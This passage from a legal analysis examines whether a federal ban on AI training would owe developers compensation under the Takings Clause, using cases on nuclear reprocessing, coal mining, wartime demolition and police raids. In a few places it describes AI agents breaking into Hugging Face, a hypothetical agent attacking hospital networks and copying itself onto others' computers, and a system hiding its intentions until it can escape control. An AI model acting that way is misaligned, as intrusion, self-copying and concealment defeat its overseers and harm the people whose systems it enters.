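NL Industries had contracted to carry nuclear fuel to and from Barnwell. By 1977 it had spent $15.5 million on shielded transport equipment and had obtained all the necessary licences from the Commission, but Carter's decision made the equipment useless.

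NL Industries also sued, and lost on the same day as Allied-General. Judge Nichols (1988), in *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States*, thought its claim had every weakness of Allied-General's, plus the weakness that the government had acted against Allied-General, not NL Industries. He reasoned that losing a customer is not a taking, relying on *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), in which a buyer lost a valuable steel contract after the government made the steel company sell its entire output to the government. The Department of Justice's *NL Industries, Inc., Petitioner v. United States of America* (1988) quotes the main point of *Omnia*, that frustrating a contract and appropriating it are "essentially different things".

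This would greatly reduce the number of companies with a claim after an AI ban. Builders of data centres, power companies and makers of cooling equipment have invested expecting AI developers to keep buying from them. A ban on training would hurt many of them without restricting their property, and under *NL Industries* they would get nothing. Chipmakers would be in the same position over lost sales, unless the ban also restricted the chips in their warehouses.

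NL Industries had also claimed that the government broke an implied contract, and the trial court still had to decide that claim. A supplier with an actual promise from officials might do better by suing over it.

### Testing the comparison with AI

Barnwell could have contributed to a nuclear attack only if a foreign government or a terrorist group had obtained plutonium and made a weapon from it. Nobody thought Allied-General itself would build a bomb. An AI ban based on misuse would rest on a similar series of decisions by other people. Fewer such decisions are needed if the fear is that a model will escape its developer's control, because no criminal has to act first.

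Much of the concern was about American diplomacy rather than Barnwell's own plutonium. The Commission explained in 1978 that reprocessing fuel at home while asking other countries not to would "undermine the credibility" of American efforts against nuclear weapons. For the purposes of the case, both sides agreed that the plant was a "bargaining chip" in international negotiations. Yannello noted that, apart from those negotiations, no agency or court had found that running the plant would endanger anyone. The government meanwhile kept operating its own reprocessing plant nearby.

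The Federal Circuit therefore accepted a much looser connection between the property and the catastrophe than judges usually accept in nuisance cases. It did not ask how likely a stolen bomb was, or how much closing Barnwell would reduce that risk. If courts applied the same standard to AI, even MIRI's low limit would be easy to defend. An American company training a harmless model could make it harder to persuade China to stop, just as a perfectly secure plant at Barnwell would have made it harder to persuade France.

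But a bargaining chip is something valuable that its holder trades for something else. If the United States gave up one company's plant, Barnwell, in the hope that other countries would hold back too, it did so for everyone's safety, which is a good reason to compensate the company. Scalia's objection in *Lucas*, that any benefit can be described as preventing a harm, seems stronger here than against an ordinary safety rule. A developer with a harmless training run could raise the same objection, but one whose own model was dangerous would have a weaker case than Allied-General did.

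The evidence of danger was also firmer than it is for superintelligence. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained plutonium, so no court had to decide whether plutonium could destroy a city. People did disagree about how much closing American plants would slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

For procedural reasons, the size of the risk was also not at issue in the case. As Yannello explained, a company that sues for compensation concedes that the government's action was valid, and must dispute its validity elsewhere. Allied-General therefore had to argue as though Carter and the Commission had been right to stop the plant. An AI developer suing for compensation would make the same concession, but under *Lucas* the government would still have to prove a nuisance if the loss was total.

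Licensing is the biggest difference between this case and a ban on AI development. The Department of Justice argued that Allied-General had never had the right to reprocess fuel and that the plant's value for that purpose had always depended on a licence. An AI developer needs no licence to run calculations on its own chips, so it could accept that argument and still say that its training was lawful when it bought the hardware. An early licensing law would remove most of this advantage for anyone who invested after it passed.

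### Whether the public-safety ground survives *Lucas*

The Federal Circuit decided *Allied-General* four years before *Lucas*. It treated the President's judgment about a threat to public safety as sufficient, much as the Court in *Mugler* had deferred to the Kansas legislature. *Lucas* ended that deference for total losses of land.

The licensing ground fits *Lucas* much better because the 1954 Act predated the plant, just as the machine-gun ban in *McCutchen* predated the bump stocks.

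The court still accepts a version of the public-safety ground for denying compensation when losses are smaller. In the 1980s, M & J Coal was removing coal pillars that earlier miners had left to support the surface in West Virginia. Houses and roads began to sink, and one resident reported a severed gas line and electric wires "as tight as a fiddle string". Federal officials made the company leave more coal in place. M & J said it lost 99,700 tons of coal and $580,000 in profit as a result. It pointed out that it had a state permit and that earlier owners had sold the right to let some of the land sink.

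In *M & J Coal Co. v. United States*, Judge Lourie (1995) ruled for the government. He accepted that the company had not lost every use of its property, but he thought the *Lucas* question of what an owner's title includes was useful for partial losses too, and that a court should ask it before applying the Penn Central test. Citing *Keystone* and *Mugler*, he held that M & J's deeds could not have given it a right to cause damage "or a substantial risk of damage" to public health or safety. Its state permit did not help, because the permit could not limit the federal government's power to deal with an imminent danger.

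The phrase about substantial risk helps a government that wants to ban AI training. A developer may claim only a partial loss to avoid the nuisance argument, but under *M & J Coal* the government could raise public safety at the start and perhaps win without any balancing. The ruling also weakens the argument, based on *Loveladies*, that a state's approval of an activity shows it was not a nuisance.

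The facts, though, were far less speculative than a forecast about superintelligence. Officials could see the cracks, and an administrative tribunal had found an imminent danger. When M & J's owners acquired the rights in 1981, a 1977 federal statute already allowed inspectors to stop dangerous mining. Lourie relied on both that statute and the general principle, so it is hard to know whether the principle alone would have been enough.

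The Federal Circuit does not appear to have overruled *Allied-General*. Its three-judge panels normally have to follow earlier panels unless the full court or the Supreme Court has changed the law. A developer would argue that *Lucas* did change it, and the government would reply that *Lucas* concerned total losses of land. The government has the stronger argument if the company can still use its chips, but the court has seemed reluctant to rely on the broad rule. In *McCutchen* it relied on the older statute rather than the trial judge's public-safety reasoning. According to inversecondemnation, it also rejected a police-power defence after federal dams flooded private land during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, although that was a physical taking. A panel hearing an AI case would probably look for a narrower way to rule for the government before relying on *Allied-General*.

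### Gold mines and a heliport

In 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War, ordered the closure of gold mines it considered inessential. It wanted their miners and equipment to go to mines producing copper and other metals needed for the war. The owners sought compensation, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The Court reasoned that the government had not occupied or used the mines, and that temporary economic restrictions in wartime were minor compared with the uncompensated loss of life.

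Nobody claimed that digging for gold endangered the public, so *Central Eureka* allows the government to avoid paying without proving that the property is dangerous. That would help the government in an AI case. But the order lasted less than three years and ended in 1945, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. A short pause on training during a war or comparable emergency would resemble the gold mine order much more than a permanent peacetime ban would. Justice John Marshall Harlan II, whose grandfather wrote *Mugler*, dissented because the Board had shut the mines completely to push the miners into other work.

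The government relied on a different kind of rule after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Aviation officials grounded nearly all civilian flights. They let flights resume at Washington's main airport in October 2001 and at three smaller ones in February 2002, but not at a heliport that Air Pegasus ran in the city. The company had leased the land until 2010, and the lease allowed almost no other use. Air Pegasus gave up the lease in September 2002 and sued.

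The Court of Federal Claims (2004) dismissed the suit. It reasoned that the federal government had controlled the navigable airspace since the 1920s, much as it controls navigable rivers, so a tenant on the ground had no property right to helicopter flights. It treated this control as a background principle under *Lucas*. It also called the restrictions "appropriate and responsible" for a site so close to the White House and the Capitol.

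Air Pegasus replied on appeal that it claimed only the right under its lease to have helicopters take off and land, not any airspace. In *Air Pegasus of D.C., Inc. v. United States*, Judge Schall (2005) wrote for the court, affirming the dismissal over Judge Pauline Newman's dissent.

The government did not have to show that anyone planned to attack from that heliport, or estimate the chance of an attack. That may help defend a ban based on an uncertain danger, but only to a limited extent, because the government won on the basis of its long-established control of the sky. The Court of Federal Claims asked whether a company's right depended on the regulations or existed independently of them. It contrasted Air Pegasus with United Nuclear, a mining company that had won compensation in 1990 because its rights came from leases with the Navajo. An AI developer would compare itself to United Nuclear,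 because it owns its chips and has never needed federal permission to train a model on them.

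## Emergencies and the dispute over a general police-power exemption

A government that destroys property to stop an immediate disaster can avoid paying compensation without showing that the owner lacked a licence or was committing a nuisance. This exception, called necessity, is older than the Constitution, and courts have kept it narrow. Some appeals courts go further and exempt nearly everything a government does under its police power, even without an emergency. If they are right, a ban on AI training would probably be exempt, and the government could avoid most of the argument about how likely extinction is.

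### Houses in the path of a fire

In November 1872 a fire burned down much of central Boston. Officials blew up buildings to create firebreaks, and a claimant named Bowditch asked the city to pay for one of them. A Massachusetts statute provided compensation for some demolitions, but only if several fire officers had jointly ordered them, and Bowditch could not prove that they had. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1880), the U.S. Supreme Court therefore applied the common law, under which anyone could destroy property "in cases of actual necessity" to stop a fire from spreading, without having to compensate the owner.

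The Court was applying state law, as Justice Sotomayor (2024) points out in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, but later takings decisions have relied on *Bowditch*. The most important of these is *United States v. Caltex* (1952). On 31 December 1941, as Japanese troops were entering Manila, the U.S. Army demolished the oil terminals of Caltex and other companies. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. Seven justices held that it owed nothing for the terminals because the Army had destroyed them to deny the enemy a strategic asset.

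Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He pointed out that the terminals were not a nuisance. The Army had destroyed them to help win the war, so he thought the public should pay for them, as it pays for food that an army requisitions.

In both cases the owner would almost certainly have lost the property anyway. A building that flames will reach within the hour has almost no market value, so its owner loses little when firemen blow it up. The government could make the same argument about AI, since a training run that ends in human extinction would earn nothing, but the argument works only when the loss is close to certain. At a 5 per cent chance of extinction, the median in the large survey of AI researchers, the danger would lower the expected value of a $3 billion cluster of chips by at most $150 million. The reduction would really be far smaller, because the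 survey asked about the next hundred years and chips last only a few years.

Necessity covers more than fire and war. When Justice Scalia preserved it in *Lucas*, he included destruction that forestalls "other grave threats" to people's lives and property. A dangerous AI system could be such a threat, but the requirements of an actual emergency and imminent danger are harder to meet.

### The burned timber in *TrinCo*

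The Federal Circuit takes those conditions seriously. In the summer of 2008, wildfires burned through a national forest in northern California. Forest Service crews lit fires to burn up the fuel in the wildfires' path, and these destroyed 1,782 acres of timber on land owned by a company called TrinCo, which put its loss at about $6.6 million.

In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), the Federal Circuit revived a claim for compensation for timber the government had burned while fighting a wildfire. The trial court had dismissed the claim because it considered fighting a wildfire a case of necessity. The Federal Circuit held that the existence of a wildfire in the forest was not enough, and that the government had to show an actual emergency and an imminent danger that made burning TrinCo's timber necessary. The judges also thought it would be remarkable if the government could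 burn private timber without paying for it when it could just as easily have burned its own.

The Supreme Court had been equally strict in *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), in which an army officer had forced a trader to bring his wagons and goods on a campaign in Mexico. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that an officer could take private property only if the danger was immediate or the need was too urgent to wait for the civil authorities. The officer had to pay for the goods himself.

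Under *TrinCo*, a government defending an AI ban would need evidence that the danger was imminent and that averting it required sacrificing the particular owner's property, not just that AI is dangerous in general.

### Three police raids

Most recent disputes about emergencies concern innocent people whose homes or shops police wrecked while chasing someone else.

In July 2020 an armed fugitive who had kidnapped a 15-year-old girl hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. He let the girl go but told police he would shoot it out with them. They fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the doors and flattened the fence with an armoured vehicle. By the time they got in, he had killed himself. The damage came to about $50,000, and Baker's insurer refused to pay, as insurers usually do when the government causes a loss.

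A jury awarded Baker nearly $60,000, but the Fifth Circuit reversed in 2023. The city had argued that it never has to pay for property it destroys under its police power, and the judges rejected that as contrary to precedent. They adopted a narrower rule, under which the government owes nothing if officers objectively needed to damage the property during an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. Baker lost because she had agreed that the police acted properly. Her lawyers announced in the Institute for Justice's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Case of Innocent Texas Woman* (2024) that she was getting compensation anyway, after five years of litigation.

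When the Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's case in November 2024, Sotomayor wrote a statement, which Justice Neil Gorsuch joined. She accepted that *Bowditch* and *Caltex* suggest an exception for property that would have been destroyed anyway. But the police could have left Baker's house standing, at some risk to themselves and the neighbours. Sotomayor therefore called its destruction "necessary, but not inevitable" and considered it an open question whether the old cases extend to it.

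The Ninth Circuit decided a case about a similar raid in November 2025. In August 2022, a fugitive running from federal marshals threw Carlos Pena out of his Los Angeles print shop and barricaded himself inside. According to The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Reject Police Militarization?*, a police team filled the shop with tear gas, searched it after a 13-hour standoff, and found nobody there. Pena lost about $60,000 and moved what was left of his business into a garage. The trial judge had ruled against him solely because the police were using the police power. Reason's *Police Destroyed Innocent People's Property—and Left Them With the Bill* (2026) explains that the appeals court denied payment on a narrower ground, that officers had acted reasonably "in the necessary defense of public safety", and did not decide whether every use of the police power is exempt.

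Amy Hadley's case shows how much further the broad rule can go. In June 2022 police in South Bend, Indiana, wrongly concluded from an internet address that a fugitive was in her house. Her 15-year-old son came out with his hands up, and Hadley told the officers that her security cameras showed nobody else inside. They fired about 30 tear gas canisters through the windows anyway, then ransacked the rooms. Her insurance covered only part of her loss of about $16,000.

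The Seventh Circuit ruled against Hadley in October 2025. Judge Joshua Kolar wrote that the Fifth Amendment "does not require the state to compensate" for damage that police cause while executing a lawful search warrant. One of Hadley's lawyers, quoted by Wimer (2025), said the panel had considered itself bound by *Johnson v. Manitowoc County* (2011), in which investigators had damaged a landlord's property while looking for evidence of a murder.

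Hadley could plausibly have argued that there was no real emergency at her house. A court applying the Fifth Circuit's rule would have had to consider that argument, but under the Seventh Circuit's rule it made no difference. The two rules would differ in the same way if officials erased an AI model because of a false report that it had escaped.

### The case for a general exemption

The broad rule also has support in the Federal Circuit. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), prosecutors were investigating a pharmacy for illegally selling prescription drugs over the internet. They seized its stock, which included about $150,000 worth of drugs belonging to AmeriSource, a wholesaler nobody accused of a crime. The government kept the drugs as evidence until they expired. The court held that seizing property to enforce criminal law is not taking it for public use, so AmeriSource received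 no compensation.

*AmeriSource* draws on *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), in which the Supreme Court let a state confiscate a couple's jointly owned car after the husband had sex with a prostitute in it. The wife was innocent, but the justices held that a government need not pay for property it lawfully acquires under a power other than eminent domain, the power to force owners to sell their property.

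Decent reasons support an exemption like this. Prosecutors could hardly work if they had to pay rent on every piece of evidence. The Sixth Circuit also pointed out that owners in a case like Baker's could not identify any tradition of treating police damage during a lawful arrest as a taking, which might persuade a judge who cares about history.

But the exemption cannot cover everything a state does under its police power, because then hardly any regulation could be a taking. In *Mahon*, Pennsylvania used its police power to protect houses from mining and still had to pay or give up the law. In *Loretto*, the Supreme Court accepted New York's rule about cable boxes as a valid use of the police power and treated the question of payment separately. South Carolina's building ban in *Lucas* was also a police-power measure.

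Pena's lawyers made a related point in their petition to the Supreme Court, which Reason's *Innocent Property Owners Deserve 'Just Compensation' When Cops Wreck Their Homes* (2026) quotes. They argued that courts misunderstand the Takings Clause when they deny payment because the government had a good reason, since the clause "starts from the assumption" that the reason is good. A government that seizes land for a hospital has an excellent reason and still pays. This is a strong answer to the broad exemption, but a weaker one to the older argument that an owner never had the right to endanger other people, which an AI developer would still have to rebut.

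Other appeals courts have disagreed with one another. The Fourth Circuit ruled against a beekeeper whose bees died when a South Carolina county sprayed for mosquitoes, but it said that acts under the police power are not automatically exempt. The Tenth Circuit ruled for a Colorado town whose police had wrecked a family's house to catch an armed shoplifter, on the ground that acts under the police power are not takings.

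### The Houston reservoirs

*Alban v. United States*, decided by the Federal Circuit on 22 December 2025, is the most relevant of these decisions to a federal AI ban. The Army Corps of Engineers had built two dams west of Houston to protect the city from floods, with reservoirs that are usually dry. The Corps bought only the land it expected smaller storms to flood, though it knew a severe storm would push water past that land and had considered buying more. In 2017, Hurricane Harvey filled the reservoirs and flooded private property upstream.

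The government argued that the owners had always held their land subject to the police power, and so had lost nothing that belonged to them. According to inversecondemnation, the government admitted that the court had already "rejected versions of those arguments" and was raising them again mainly to preserve them for a further appeal. The judges rejected them again and held that the government had taken a flowage easement, a permanent right to flood the land from time to time.

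The government's necessity defence also failed. The owners had done nothing resembling a nuisance, and the government was not responding to an "unforeseeable exigency", because its own engineers had predicted the flooding. It had chosen to protect people downstream by letting the water rise on those upstream, and the judges thought the public as a whole should bear the cost of that choice.

Under *Alban*, the government cannot defeat every takings claim in the Federal Circuit by citing the police power. The court can reconcile the two decisions by reading *AmeriSource* to cover only seizures made to enforce the law. On that reading, the government could hold a company's chips as evidence that it had trained an illegal model and owe nothing for the delay, but it would need another defence against a company that obeyed the ban and sued over its losses.

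Still, *Alban* differs from an AI case because flooding, unlike a ban on training, is a physical taking. The court also left *Allied-General* in place.

The reason about choosing between citizens is harder to apply. It seems to conflict with *Miller v. Schoene*, in which Virginia chose apples over cedars without paying for the cedars' value. The best way to reconcile them is to distinguish the cedars, which carried the fungus, from the houses upstream of the dams, which did not cause the flooding. A developer whose model really might escape and kill people is in the position of the cedar owners. If Congress halted a harmless training run mainly to persuade China to halt dangerous ones, the developer would be much more like the upstream homeowners.

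### What the Supreme Court declined to decide

Hadley and Pena both asked the Supreme Court to decide whether uses of the police power are exempt from the requirement to pay compensation. The Court declined to hear either case on 19 October 2026 (Buehler 2026, *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split*).

Sotomayor, again joined by Gorsuch, published a statement that day in a third case, *O'Donnell v. City of Chicago*, according to Reason's *The Occasional Left-Right Sotomayor-Gorsuch Alliance on Liberty-Related Cert. Opinions* (2026), a list by the law professor Eugene Volokh. The case is about parking tickets. Chicago can seize and sell any car belonging to someone with as few as two tickets left unpaid for over a year. Ryan O'Donnell owed $524, and the city had his car sold for scrap for $273, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket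 lawsuit*. Michael Goree lost his car over tickets on a vehicle that belonged to the co-signer of his car loan. On the same day that the Federal Circuit decided *Alban*, the Seventh Circuit had held that towing and disposing of cars enforces the traffic code and therefore isn't a taking.

In the statement, Sotomayor suspected that Chicago was collecting debts rather than protecting anyone. She observed that few courts had explained where a police-power exception comes from, and she called it an "open question" whether any of their approaches fits the Supreme Court's precedents, as Reason quotes her. But she wanted the lower courts to consider the problem further before the justices took it up, and meanwhile urged them to "carefully and narrowly define" when the police power excuses a government from paying.

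A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and four justices must vote to hear one. The statement shows only that two of the nine, one liberal and one conservative, distrust the broad exemption. Their doubts were strongest where the city profited from what it seized. Those doubts would matter for an AI law under which officials confiscated chips and then used or sold them, but much less for one that only stopped training.

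Hadley is also seeking compensation under the Indiana Constitution. State constitutions sometimes protect owners better than the Fifth Amendment does, but they do not bind Congress, so a developer could not use one against a federal ban.

### Stopping one model and stopping all of them

Suppose an AI agent is breaking into hospital networks, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and its developer cannot or will not stop it. Officials cut the power to its servers and erase the model. This is close to the burning building in *Bowditch* because the attack is under way, officials can trace its source through network traffic records, and people could die while a court considers the matter. Unlike Baker or Pena, the developer also created the danger, so the government could probably raise a nuisance defense too.

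Even then, necessity would excuse only the measures needed to deal with the emergency. If unplugging a network cable would have ended the attack, the developer could fairly object to officials erasing weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. The government could easily defend keeping the servers off for a week while investigators find out what happened, but after a year it would need a different justification because the emergency would be over.

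The police raid cases are a better guide to how third parties would be treated. If the agent copied itself onto a university's computers without its consent and officials had to wipe them, the university would be in Baker's position, with the agent as the fugitive. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, and probably the Ninth's, the university would get no compensation if wiping the computers was necessary. Sotomayor's distinction would help the university, because its computers would not necessarily have been ruined otherwise. An innocent owner like this would have the most sympathetic claim of anyone seeking compensation after an AI emergency.

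Necessity is a poor fit for a permanent ban on large training runs, because MIRI wants the halt to come early, and nobody can say whether that would be two years before the disaster or thirty. MIRI's draft gives owners 120 days to move their chips, which is sensible for a treaty but too slow for a response to immediate danger, such as a fire. Congress would also have to debate and pass the statute that imposes the ban. Necessity exists for officials who must act without time to decide who should bear the cost, and a legislature that can hold hearings has time to decide that.

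A short halt after a serious escape is a closer question. If one company's model escaped, the government might order every company using the same training method to stop for a month, as firefighters clear houses that have not yet caught fire. Under *TrinCo*, the government would need evidence that the other models were likely to escape soon, which would be easier to show for a shorter halt.

### If waiting leaves no time to act

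Supporters of a ban have a serious objection to requiring that the danger be imminent. Firemen can see a fire coming down the street, but a capable AI system might hide its intentions until it no longer needed to, and then act faster than officials could. OpenAI learned only afterwards that its own agents had probably carried out the July break-in. If the danger becomes visible only when nobody can stop it, an imminence rule would exempt the government from paying compensation only after it had failed to prevent the harm.

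American courts recognized early that hesitating in an emergency can be dangerous. In *Respublica v. Sparhawk* (1788), Pennsylvania's highest court retold a story about the Great Fire of London in 1666. In the story, the Lord Mayor refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down because he feared the owners would sue him, and half the city burned as a result.

*Caltex* also gives the government an argument about imminence. When the Army blew up the terminals in Manila, any harm from Japanese forces using them was still weeks or months away, but the Army was about to lose its last chance to destroy them. A government lawyer could argue that imminence should always mean this, so that officials may act when the chance to prevent a disaster is about to pass, however far off the disaster is. That reading seems sensible, but it would not be enough for most versions of an AI ban, because the Army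 could see the Japanese troops arriving and nobody can say which training run is the last one that officials could safely stop.

The same difficulty has arisen in international law. Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube in 1989 and later pleaded necessity, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were too uncertain. The decision has no authority in an American takings case, but it distinguishes how soon a danger will arrive from how certain it is, which the word "imminent" tends to blur. MIRI's argument responds well to the objection that the danger is too far off, but it is weak against the objection that the danger may never come.

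The argument about waiting is a strong reason to let Congress act early, which the Takings Clause already allows because a ban stays in force while the owners sue. But the argument does not explain why the developers should bear the whole cost instead of the taxpayers whom the ban protects. Supporters could reply that a Congress expecting to pay hundreds of billions of dollars would delay, as the Lord Mayor did. That is a real risk, though a smaller one than in the Lord Mayor's case, because he was afraid he would have to pay for the houses himself.

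## Who enacts the ban and how it is written

A state that banned AI training could defend the ban in its own courts under its police power and nuisance law. Congress has no general police power, and there is very little federal nuisance law, so the government's lawyers would probably have to defend a national ban using the law of the state where the data centre is. The wording of the statute could help or hurt their case.

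### A state ban and a federal one

A state legislature can forbid large training runs simply because it thinks they endanger people. A developer that wanted compensation would normally have to sue in that state's courts, because states are mostly immune from such claims in federal court. Those courts would also decide whether state nuisance law already barred the training. In *Lucas's Unlikely Legacy*, Blumm and Ritchie (2005) doubt that the U.S. Supreme Court can do much to limit decisions on background principles, because many depend on how state courts interpret state law.

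A state ban would also cost a developer less than a national one. The company could move its chips to a neighbouring state and finish the training run there, so it would lose little more than the cost of moving and part of the value of its building. Because development could continue elsewhere, the ban would do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

Congress would most likely enact the ban under its power over interstate commerce. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm, because many such farmers together affect the national market. The Court has been stricter since 1995, when it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. Training a model to sell access to it clearly is an economic activity. A university that trained a model purely for research would have a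 slightly better argument against the ban, but would probably lose too.

If the United States signed a treaty like MIRI's, Congress could also rely on its power to carry out treaties. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, after lower courts had struck down a similar law that had no treaty behind it. Some justices have since doubted how far this power goes. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court refused to apply the chemical weapons statute to a woman who smeared irritants on a rival's doorknob, and three justices wanted to limit the treaty power itself.

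None of these powers removes the duty to pay compensation. The Supreme Court said in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. The government might cite an old statute that bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing claims "growing out of" a treaty. But in 1981, after the government suspended American companies' lawsuits against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran, the Supreme Court saw "no jurisdictional obstacle" to a takings claim in that court.

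Developers may also argue that only a state can use a police-power exception, because the federal government has no police power. This argument is weak because Justice Brandeis held Congress to the same standard as a state in the Prohibition cases, and the Federal Circuit accepted public safety as a federal defence in *Allied-General*.

### Whose law the government can use

Federal judges have had no general common law to apply since 1938, so ordinary nuisance law is state law. In *Loveladies*, a New Jersey wetlands case, the Federal Circuit reasoned that the federal government's power to restrict land use without risking a taking therefore comes from state nuisance law, and that federal officials use that power "at the risk of an absence of state authority" (as reproduced in the Environmental Law Reporter).

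After agreeing to let the company build, New Jersey's officials wrote to the Army Corps of Engineers that the project was a "throwback" to the shore development of the 1950s and that a refusal seemed appropriate. The letter did not help the government's case. A governor's letter supporting an AI ban would probably not help either if the state had spent years approving data centres. The judges limited their analysis to land, leaving open whether it applies to chips.

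State nuisance law matters even when a developer has lost only part of its property's value. In *Appolo Fuels v. United States* (2004), which Blumm and Ritchie quote, the Federal Circuit treated it as settled that the government can defeat a Penn Central claim, regardless of the other factors, by showing that the activity was a nuisance under state law.

It is less clear whether the federal government can rely on state law that the state has not enforced. Judge Wiese of the Court of Federal Claims gave opposite answers within two years. In *Rith Energy v. United States* (1999), federal officials had stopped a coal mine in Tennessee that threatened groundwater. He thought it did not matter whether state or federal officials enforced the limit, so long as state law already contained it. In *Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District v. United States* (2001), federal officials had cut farmers'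 water supplies to protect endangered fish. California law might have allowed the same cut, but California had not made it, and he would not let the federal government do so in the state's place.

Blumm and Ritchie prefer *Rith*, and they seem right. *Lucas* makes compensation depend on what the owner had a right to do, and that right is the same whichever official enforces the limit. If judges followed *Tulare Lake* instead, Texas could expose the federal government to claims by not restricting its AI developers.

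Federal law can also supply background principles. The usual example is the navigation servitude, the federal government's old right to keep rivers and harbours open without paying the people who own the land under the water. Justice Scalia mentioned it in *Lucas*, and the Federal Circuit accepted it as a background principle in *Palm Beach Isles Associates v. United States* (2000). In 1996, a plurality of the same court wrote in the Vermont bicycle-trail case that only state nuisance law counts, but a plurality opinion does not bind later judges.

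A state can also use federal law in this way. Oregon refused to let a mining company discharge waste into the state's waters, and the company demanded compensation. An Oregon court rejected the demand because a federal act of 1877 had separated water rights from mining claims nearly a century before the company acquired its claims.

No federal law of this kind covers computing, which is a difficulty for an AI ban. The federal export controls imposed on advanced chips since 2022 might defeat a claim over lost sales to China, but they have never restricted how American companies use chips at home.

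Developers can also spread one training run over several states. A company might split a run between Oklahoma and Tennessee, where courts demand much stronger proof of a future harm than Oklahoma courts do. A federal judge applying both states' laws could find that the Oklahoma half of the run was a nuisance and the Tennessee half was not. The government would then owe nothing for the chips in Oklahoma but might have to pay for those in Tennessee. Both sites would hold identical copies of the weights, so the judge might apply the law of the company's headquarters state to them, perhaps California, even though no training took place there.

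The federal common law on interstate pollution would avoid this patchwork by applying one rule everywhere. The ban would not displace it for this purpose, because the *Lucas* test depends on the law as it stood before the ban. But no court appears to have applied this common law to computing.

### Why the ban cannot be its own background principle

Under *Lucas*, the ban cannot itself count as a background principle against a company that already owned its chips when Congress acted, because such principles cannot be "newly legislated or decreed". The government might hope for a stronger case against anyone who buys a data centre afterwards, since that buyer knows about the ban and presumably pays less because of it.

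*Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* limits that argument. A company that Anthony Palazzolo controlled bought marshland in Westerly, Rhode Island, in 1959. The state restricted filling salt marshes in the 1970s, and in 1978 the company lost its charter, so the land passed to him personally. He claimed $3.15 million because he could not develop it, but Rhode Island's highest court ruled that he could not challenge rules older than his title.

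The U.S. Supreme Court (2001) reversed that part of the ruling. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's case summary, *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island*, Justice Kennedy's majority held that a law does not become a background principle for later owners just because a legislature enacted it. Otherwise a state could avoid paying for an unreasonable restriction by waiting for the land to change hands. The Court did not say when, if ever, an old statute does become a background principle.

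The Court found that Palazzolo had not suffered a total loss, because he could still build on a dry part of the property worth $200,000. A state judge dismissed his claim for compensation in July 2005, after Palazzolo had spent 19 years trying to develop 18 acres of the marsh, according to the Rhode Island Coastal Resources Management Council's *CRMC hails RI Court decision on Westerly property owner* (2005). The judge found that the development would have been a public nuisance because it would have polluted a nearby pond. Rhode Island therefore won by proving that state law already forbade the harm, and the federal government would have to prove the same about AI.

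The date of purchase still matters. According to *History, Takings Jurisprudence, and Palazzolo* (2002), at least five justices considered it relevant in most takings cases. Under the Penn Central test, a company that buys an idle data centre cheaply after the ban will struggle to show that it reasonably expected to use the centre for the banned training.

### A licensing law passed before the investment

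Congress would be in a much stronger position if it passed a licensing law now and refused licences later, as it did with nuclear plants under the Atomic Energy Act. *Palazzolo* is different, even though the law there was also older than the owner's title, because an earlier owner had bought the marsh when he was still free to fill it. A chip made after the licensing law would never have had an owner who was free to train a large model on it without permission.

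Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that invest under rules they know may change. Miller and Abram describe a satellite company that had contracted for a place on the space shuttle. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, the President limited the shuttle to cargo that needed it or served national security. The trial judge thought it "an exercise in blind optimism" to assume that space policy would stay the same, and found that the government had not taken the company's contract rights. An appeals court later reversed the decision on other grounds. An AI company that took out a licence after the Hugging Face attack would be in much the same position as the satellite company.

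A vague law would not be enough to protect the government from compensation claims. Even the trial judge in the bicycle-trail case, who found for the government, thought that "general regulatory authority" over railways could not defeat the owners' claim by itself. A useful AI licensing law would therefore name the activity, such as training above a stated number of FLOP, and let officials refuse or withdraw permission because of catastrophic risk, including risks not yet identified.

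In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The order showed that the government was paying attention, but it did not forbid any run or require permission for one. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A licensing law does little about chips that companies already own, because the licence requirement is itself a new restriction on those owners. That problem shrinks as companies replace their chips. If they do so about every five years, then five years after the law passed they would have bought nearly all their chips knowing that they might not get a licence.

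Officials would also have to be careful about what they promise. In the 1980s regulators persuaded a company called Winstar to take over a failing savings bank by letting it count the bank's shortfall as an asset for 35 years. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contract. If a licence guaranteed an AI company several years of training, a ban could let the company sue for breach of contract even if it had no takings claim.

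### Drafting choices

A judge deciding whether training is a nuisance will notice whether Congress treated it as one. A court that finds a nuisance orders the owner to stop, but doesn't give the owner's equipment to someone else. So Congress should forbid the training and leave the chips where they are, as Scher and colleagues mostly propose. Acquiring the chips for the government's own purposes would suggest that they are valuable public assets, and would also trigger the rule on physical takings.

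Exempting existing developers would undermine the nuisance argument against everyone else, although it would avoid the largest compensation claims. South Carolina's nuisance argument had a similar weakness when the state barred David Lucas from building on his lots while houses stood next door. Letting every company run its existing models is legally safer, because it does not favour any one of them.

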